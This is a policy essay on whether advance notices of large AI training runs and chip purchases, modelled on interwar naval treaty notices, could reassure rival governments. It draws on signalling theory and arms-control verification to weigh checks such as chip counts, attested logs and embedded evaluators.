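This is good evidence that a developer can identify a large run as a distinct project, even when it consists of reinforcement learning on an existing model. It is less useful as a model for a notice, because the two posts gave no size, location or expected duration for the run and left some doubt about whether it had already begun. OpenAI called it "planned" in August, then wrote in September that it had "restarted" it. A rival would have wanted to know whether the run had begun, and the treaty's rule on keel dates would have required OpenAI to say.

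OpenAI's next announcement came later still. The company paused its most advanced training again in September after a research model gained limited internet access through a configuration error. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October and that the company announced this on 23 October. That 22-day delay would have met the 1930 treaty's deadline of one month after the keel was laid, but not the 1936 requirement.

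Companies may soon write most of what a notice would contain for their own internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. According to IT之家, under the guidelines several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the documents, and each could veto the run. A company that followed this procedure would already have a dated description of the run, and its government would need to request only a few lines of it.

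### Whether a chip order is closer to a keel

Giving notice of compute purchases would avoid some of these difficulties. A company that wants 100,000 more chips has to order them, find a site and secure the electricity. Construction usually takes many months, as it did at Huawei's Horinger site. A four-month notice before construction would therefore delay the project proportionally much less than it would a training run. The entries are also easier to define, because a chip has a model number and a building has an address. Satellites can later confirm at least that the building exists.

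A notice of this kind would also cover the gains that a notice of training misses. With more chips, a country can train larger models, run more experiments, or spend more computation on each answer from its existing models. Efficiency would still affect how much each chip could do, but a rival that knew the total number of chips could at least estimate the upper limit on these activities combined.

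A large chip order therefore resembles the laying of a keel more closely than the start of a run does in timing and physical commitment. It is a poorer match in purpose, because the owner of a new data centre can decide later what to use it for. Governments could deal with this by sending two notices, one several months before construction and a shorter one about three weeks before each large run. In the example, rivals would have learned of Example AI's 100,000 chips well before May 2027. They would learn from the later notice that the company was about to use all of them on one model for most of the autumn and winter.

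## Can a notice reassure a rival that cannot check it?

A true notice and a false one can look identical, so a government that distrusts the sender has no obvious reason to feel safer after reading either. Political scientists who study signalling have formalized this objection. There are several good replies, but each depends on conditions that were mostly missing between 1937 and 1939. Limited checks would make notices about AI more believable, but they would also reveal to a rival things the sender would rather hide.

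### Why a free statement should change nothing

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why governments fight when a settlement would leave both of them better off. He imagines two states that can either divide $100 or fight for the whole sum at a cost of $20 each. If each is certain of winning, each values war at $80 and will accept no less, so no division satisfies both. If they agreed that their chances were even, each would value war at only $30, and both would prefer any division that gave each of them more than that. They could therefore avoid a war by sharing what they knew about their forces.

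Fearon thinks rival states often fail to tell each other the truth about their strength because each has a reason to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better settlement, or conceal it because the truth would help an enemy strike first. In his model, one state can announce what it would fight for before the other decides how much to take. If the first state loses nothing by making the announcement, the second usually takes the same amount whatever it hears. If a particular announcement led the second state to take less, every state in the first position would make it, whether or not it was true.

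His historical example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The warning was true, but the Germans gave it little weight because Russia would have issued it whether or not it was true.

Warship notices describe hardware, which is easier to check than a willingness to fight, but the same reasoning applies if nobody checks. If Britain would build less after reading that the Bismarck displaced 35,000 tons, Germany had a reason to report 35,000 tons whatever the ship's true displacement. Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when a false version is as easy to make as a true one.

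A statement is believable only if making it would hurt a liar more than an honest government. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways to achieve this. Leaders can tie their hands by making a commitment they would suffer for breaking, or sink costs by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops. An honest government loses less by tying its hands than by sinking costs, because it never suffers the penalty for breaking its commitment.

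Andrew Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) applies this approach to governments that want to reassure each other. In his model, trustworthy governments can do so if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* tested the model in laboratory experiments and found strong support for the direction of the effects Kydd predicted, although laboratory subjects are an imperfect guide to how admirals behave.

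The 1936 naval treaty modestly bound a government to its notice, because the government could not ordinarily start more ships in a year than its programme listed. But nobody outside the receiving governments could punish a government for giving false particulars, since recipients had to keep them confidential. The four-month wait did not help distinguish honest governments from dishonest ones, because it delayed both equally.

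Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that governments generally find it harder to reassure a rival than to threaten one. A leader who backs down from a public threat looks weak at home, and fear of this makes the threat credible. Voters are less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint towards a foreign rival. Yoder cites experiments in which the public punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or not at all.

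He also points out that a hostile state has a special reason to appear cooperative while growing stronger. In the early 2000s, American observers could learn little from China's cooperation, because a hostile China would also have cooperated to avoid opposition. Germany fits this pattern. It gave Britain details of its ships while rebuilding its fleet, then ended the exchange in April 1939.

### The argument in numbers

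In a hypothetical group of 100 rival governments, 50 are honest and 50 are liars, and a government that receives a notice does not know which kind sent it. If all 100 send notices, the chance that a given sender is honest is still 50 per cent. If half of the liars stay silent, 75 notices arrive and 50 of them are true, so the chance rises to 67 per cent. If every liar sends a notice but checks expose 60 per cent of the false ones, 20 false notices remain alongside the 50 true ones, and the chance that one of the remaining senders is honest is 71 per cent.

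The next table repeats the calculation for different levels of initial trust.

| Chance that the rival is honest before any notice | All liars send notices, no checks | Half the liars stay silent, no checks | All liars send notices, checks catch 60 per cent | Half stay silent, checks catch 60 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 20 | 33 | 38 | 56 |
| 50 per cent | 50 | 67 | 71 | 83 |
| 80 per cent | 80 | 89 | 91 | 95 |

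These figures assume that the checks never flag an honest government. If they also wrongly flagged one true notice in ten, then among 100 rivals of whom 90 are honest, they would flag nine honest governments and six liars. A flagged rival would more likely be honest than not. A government that treated every discrepancy as proof of cheating would wreck a mostly honest exchange, so it would do better to ask for an explanation first.

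How sure a government needs to be that its rival is honest depends on what it stands to lose. If being deceived would be twice as bad as an unnecessary arms race, the government should relax once it is more than 67 per cent sure. If being deceived would be ten times as bad, it should wait until it is 91 per cent sure. Suppose the government initially thinks its rival is as likely to be lying as honest, and that liars always send notices too. Checks would then have to catch half of the false notices in the first case and nine-tenths in the second.

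A navy that learned too late that the Bismarck was 6,700 tons heavier than declared had a serious problem, but it could still respond with more ships, aircraft or submarines. A government that expects the first country with a superhuman AI to dominate the others permanently would expect to lose much more from a false notice. The same notice, backed by the same checks, could therefore satisfy one government and give another almost no reassurance.

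### What silence can reveal

Some liars might stay silent for reasons that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out separately in 1981. They studied cases where a speaker can withhold information but cannot lie, because the listener can verify any disclosure. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) applies the theory to sellers deciding how much to tell buyers about a product.

Suppose a navy is building a battleship of 35,000, 40,000, 45,000, 50,000 or 65,000 tons, and foreigners think each size equally likely. The navy wants them to believe the ship is small. It can prove the true figure or say nothing. If no navy disclosed, foreigners would assume the average, 47,000 tons, so a navy with a 35,000-ton ship would gain by disclosing. Foreigners would then expect a silent navy's ship to be 50,000 tons on average, so a navy with a 40,000-ton ship would want to disclose too. The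 same reasoning applies to each larger size until only a navy with a 65,000-ton ship stays silent, and foreigners can infer the ship's size from that silence.

This works completely only if a navy can prove a ship's size without revealing much else of value. If the proof also gave away secrets that the navy valued as highly as hiding 8,000 tons, a navy with a 50,000-ton ship would stay silent too. Foreigners could then infer only that a silent navy was building one of the two largest sizes.

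Britain and the United States reasoned in roughly this way when they invoked the escalator clause over Japan's refusal in 1938. But Britain had asked Japan only for a statement, without proof, and a government that can lie safely does not need to stay silent. If Japan had been willing to send a false figure, its answer would have been no more informative than Germany's. Applied strictly, the theory would also have led the two governments to assume that Japan was building the largest ship it could, which they did not do.

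Silence would be even harder to interpret in AI. If the United States sent no notice for three months, American companies might have planned no large runs, or a company might have failed to tell Washington about one. Governments could reduce the ambiguity by requiring regular statements that no run above the threshold is planned, much as the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required from companies. A government that wanted to hide a run would then have to lie rather than stay silent, but that would deter it only if someone could detect the lie.

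### Catching a false notice later

A lie that succeeds today may still hurt the liar if a rival discovers it next year. Fearon accepts that statements can become credible when states deal with each other repeatedly in similar situations and can build a reputation. Repetition also gives checks more chances to catch a lie. If checks independently caught 60 per cent of the remaining liars each year, only about six in 100 would escape for three years. A state that was initially as likely to be lying as honest would then have a 94 per cent chance of being honest if it had a clean record after three years. If the checks caught only 10 per cent a year, that chance would be 58 per cent.

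Real checks are not independent, however, because whatever hid a false figure the first time will often hide it again. Another year of photographs, for example, would not have exposed the false figure for the Bismarck's draught.

Even a government that discovers a lie may say nothing. *The Disclosure Dilemma*, an article on nuclear intelligence and international organisations, argues that states often want to reveal other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing how they learned about them. Britain probably kept quiet about the Italian cruiser Gorizia for political reasons instead. Italy knew its ship had been in a British dry dock, so Britain had no secret source to protect. Either way, a future liar would have learned that detection does not always lead to an accusation.

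A government that receives a false notice also needs a way to respond that would hurt the government that lied. James Morrow, whose research Lamberth and Scharre describe, studied violations of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. He found that a violation by one side almost always led the other to violate too, and that fear of this was the main reason for compliance. The equivalent response to a false notice is to stop sending one's own. Britain cancelled its forecasts to Germany in June 1939, but by then Germany had already left the exchange and was only months from war. The threat could have worked only on a government that expected to keep needing the information.

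In 1940, the historians Harold and Margaret Sprout drew a lesson from the Washington Conference. As Ernest May summarises it in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994), governments should settle the details of an agreement, police each other's performance and depend as little as possible on good will. The Sprouts published their book before the captured German files became public, so they reached this view without the evidence that best supports it. In the early Cold War, sceptics used the interwar naval agreements to argue for strict enforcement of any nuclear weapons agreement.

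Deception may also hamper a government before anyone detects it. In *Costly Concealment*, Yoder and Spaniel (2022) point out that officials must communicate to plan and carry out a hostile policy. To keep the policy secret, a government must watch its own staff and restrict who can talk to whom, which makes the policy less effective. When such secrecy is difficult, a friendly public position is therefore some evidence of friendly intentions, even though it looks like something any government could say without consequence.

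In Germany the risk of exposure was small. The naval staff recorded true and false displacements side by side in an internal memorandum, so it evidently did not expect a leak to the press. An American government that wanted to falsify a notice about a training run would need the cooperation of company employees, who change jobs often and sometimes speak to reporters. China's government probably has more power to keep company staff quiet. If so, Beijing could trust an American notice more than Washington could trust a Chinese one, and the two governments might disagree about whether the exchange was fair.

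### Unwelcome news and shared plans

Cheap talk can also be believable when it is likely to hurt the sender. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, points out that a threatened state can build weapons, look for new allies or strike first. A hostile statement risks provoking these reactions, so other states have some reason to take it seriously. In Trager's model, cheap talk can therefore change what states believe about each other's intentions. He also finds that a determined state may choose not to reveal its intentions even when revealing them would avoid a war.

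Germany's notice of December 1938 that it would build more submarines is a good example. Britain was likely to respond with more escorts, and Germany had no obvious reason to invent the news. By contrast, the statement that the Bismarck displaced only 35,000 tons was just what Britain hoped to hear, which made it less trustworthy. (Fearon would add that governments sometimes exaggerate to deter a rival, so even bad news needs some scrutiny.)

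For AI, this suggests that notices would be better at warning a rival than at reassuring it. American officials would probably believe China if it announced an exceptionally large training run, but if it announced that its companies planned only small runs for the next year, they would want a way to verify that.

Notices can still help two governments that both prefer to avoid a race. Suppose each of two navies intends to start two battleships but fears that the other will start four. Each will then build four to match the worst case, unless it believes the other's notice of two. Neither has a reason to lie if it prefers equality at two ships to a temporary advantage. Political scientists distinguish this situation from one in which each government would prefer to get ahead while the other holds back.

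Britain, France and the United States were close to the first situation, but they already had little fear of each other. Germany was closer to the second, since it was secretly planning battleships far above the agreed size.

The American and Chinese governments would have to know which situation they were in. Even if both would rather avoid a race, companies in each country also compete with domestic rivals. A Chinese notice of a modest programme might persuade American officials that they had more time, but it would give OpenAI little reason to wait for Anthropic.

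### What a truthful notice gives away

A government that gives honest notice of a training run reveals to its rival when the work will start, how large it is and where it will happen. A government that gives false notice reveals less. The honest government therefore loses more by giving notice than the liar does, whereas a signal is convincing when liars would lose more by sending it. Yoder observes that when honest governments hesitate to send strong signals because of what they would lose, liars can imitate the weak ones that remain.

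The transparency a government needs to see that its rival is complying may also reveal weaknesses that the government could exploit in an arms race or a war. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman consider this problem one of the main obstacles to arms control, and Lamberth and Scharre quote their account of it. An agreement is possible only if some level of access is high enough to reassure the government receiving notice and low enough for the one giving it to tolerate.

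Suppose chip counts would catch half of all false notices, visits to data centres three-quarters, and full access to training records 95 per cent. A government might accept visits but refuse to open its records. Suppose also that its rival initially thinks the notice is equally likely to be true or false. If being deceived would be twice as bad for the rival as racing needlessly, it would need to catch only half of false notices, so visits would be enough. If being deceived would be ten times as bad, it would need to catch nine-tenths, which would require access to the records.

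The severity of this problem depends partly on the technology. Daley describes work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that compares nuclear missiles in fixed silos with biological weapons. The silos are large and do not look like civilian buildings, so a rival can count them by satellite and learn little else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and an inspector who examines it may also learn commercial secrets. Partly for this reason, the convention banning biological weapons still has no permanent inspection system, although Daley notes that disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed.

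A battleship was more like the silo, at least once it had guns and armour. An AI data centre falls somewhere in between because it is easy to see from outside but can mix military and civilian work.

A truthful notice might also make a rival work faster. If China received the specimen notice for Example AI's run, it could reserve chips for a larger run of its own or hurry to release a model before the American one was ready. In 1936, Japan's Navy Minister raised much the same objection to publishing naval plans.

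More dangerously, a notice could mark a target. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, beginning with cyberattacks and, if necessary, going as far as strikes on data centres. If a notice gave a site and a start date, a saboteur would know where to look and how long it had to prepare. A long waiting period, meant to give the rival time to respond peacefully, would also give it more time to plan an attack.

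Outsiders can already find many of the largest American data centres, so a notice would reveal less about where they are than about when a run would happen and which site mattered most at the time. Supporters of this kind of deterrence could reply that it depends on each side seeing enough of the other's work to know when nothing alarming is happening. Even if that is right, a notice would reassure a rival only if the planned run was too small to worry it.

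Even an accurate notice may not reassure a rival. The LessWrong post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It treats private information as one cause of war but puts more weight on commitment problems, in which a state cannot bind itself to keep a bargain later. An accurate notice can remove uncertainty about what a government is building, but it cannot guarantee that the government will be generous once it has a decisive advantage. The weaker side might even conclude from the notice that it must act soon.

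According to Maurer and Maurer, Japan's decision for war in 1941 followed a similar logic. By then the United States had ordered a fleet that Japan could not match. Japanese leaders used the head start from their own earlier construction to attack before the American ships were finished. Japan did not need a treaty notice to learn of the American programme, and its leaders had other reasons for war, but knowing their rival's plans made them more willing to fight.

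### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that these problems make each other worse. A government that fears spying restricts the data it shares. The other government is then less certain that its rival is complying, and domestic opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying.

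New technology does not necessarily break the cycle. Software that can find an illegal training run in a stream of reports can also find other information, such as how often a data centre breaks down. The inspected government also has to consider what a rival might extract from stored reports in five years, using better AI systems. If it assumes the worst, better monitoring may lead it to offer less data and leave the two governments further from agreement.

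Daley supports this with the history of nuclear testing. A state can muffle the seismic signal of an underground test by setting off the device in a large enough cavity, a method called cavity decoupling. Experts agreed that the effect was real but disagreed about how easily a state could dig the cavity and keep radioactive material from escaping. Opponents of a complete test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed the practical difficulties and the risk of being caught. Daley, who draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, expects similar arguments about what size of hidden training run monitors must be able to find, and how quickly.

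His argument is persuasive about monitoring that requires the other government's cooperation, but it applies less to what a government can see for itself. Lamberth and Scharre note that the American–Soviet agreements on missiles and missile defences in the 1970s relied on each side's own intelligence collection. Each side could photograph the other's silos without permission. The cycle would have had less effect because the two sides had no inspector's access to renegotiate.

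Daley proposes that cooperative monitoring meet a requirement he calls filterability. The monitors should be able to learn whether a run complied with the rules without learning how the laboratory works, and the inspected government should be able to verify what they collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of such extra information in six narrowly defined tasks. Daley accepts that this is far from protecting a whole national AI industry against a foreign intelligence service, which can combine the reports with everything else it knows.

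Daley also wants scientists from both countries to test monitoring methods together before politicians negotiate over them. The precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested seismic monitoring for about twenty years before negotiators adopted many of its ideas in the 1996 test ban treaty. AI changes too quickly for such a long process, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that participants can revise between rounds, perhaps starting outside official channels.

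### Notices backed by limited checks

Governments do not have to choose between taking a notice on trust and opening every data centre. The following table compares some intermediate checks.

| Check | False notices it could expose | False notices it would miss | What the sender reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of chips | Runs too large for the declared chips | Extra training on declared chips | Where its computing power is, and how much it has |
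| Attested logs | Runs larger or longer than declared | Training on chips outside the system | Patterns of use, if a rival can combine many reports |
| Evaluators inside companies | Changed plans or undeclared runs at those companies | Secret projects elsewhere | Research methods and future plans |
| A rival's own satellites and spies | Large undeclared sites | What declared chips are doing | Nothing it has agreed to share |

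Chip counts are the simplest of these. A count at the site of an announced run would show whether the declared computing power was there and how much computing the site could do at most in a given time. It would not show whether the company had trained one model or several.

Attested logs would come closer to measuring the run. Special hardware could record what the chips did and prove cryptographically that the record was genuine, without disclosing the training method. A rival could then learn, for example, that a declared site had performed no more than 5e26 operations for training between September and January. This would expose a company that had understated how efficiently it used its chips, an understatement satellites cannot detect. But the proof covers only chips that carry the hardware, and it is secure only if its designers' assumptions hold. They may not hold against a state that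 controls the building and can tamper with the machines for months.

Outside evaluators could learn things that no meter records. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The White House Accord, which both companies signed later that month, also provides for outside assessment. An evaluator inside the company could see that managers had enlarged a run after announcing it, or that the model had abilities missing from the notice. Someone with similar access to the German naval high command in February 1938 could have read both the declared and the actual figures for the Bismarck.

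These are promises about safety within companies, however, and the Accord's published clauses do not provide for any report to a foreign government. Beijing would have little reason to trust an American evaluator chosen and paid by an American company. It might trust a mixed team, or an evaluator approved by both governments, but the American company would have to let people acceptable to Beijing watch its most valuable work. Washington would face the same problem in China. A company would also want to restrict what its evaluators could repeat, and a strict enough confidentiality agreement would prevent a rival from learning anything.

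*The Disclosure Dilemma* suggests one way around this. It argues that an international organisation can use sensitive information without spreading it if its arrangements for keeping secrets are good enough. Evaluators could give their findings to such a body, and it would tell the other government only whether the notice was consistent with them. The body would have to explain a negative answer in some detail, or the accused government could deny it. Both governments would also need to trust its staff and its computer security. That is a lot of trust to place in an institution that would hold the plans of every leading AI laboratory in two rival countries.

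No check at a declared site can catch a secret run that a government puts somewhere else. In the earlier example of 100 rivals, half are honest. Suppose 25 of the 50 liars cheat at declared sites, where checks catch 80 per cent of them, and the other 25 use hidden sites, where checks catch none. An unchallenged notice would then raise the chance that a rival is honest from 50 to 63 per cent. Perfect checks at the declared sites would raise it only to 67 per cent. Keeping the imperfect checks and finding half of the hidden sites would raise it to 74 per cent.

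Hidden data centres would matter less if they were too small to compete with the largest declared ones, and at present they probably are. Even so, a government that wanted grounds to trust its rival's notices might gain more from looking for undeclared data centres than from placing another evaluator in a declared one. It could do much of the searching with its own satellites and intelligence, without first negotiating for access.
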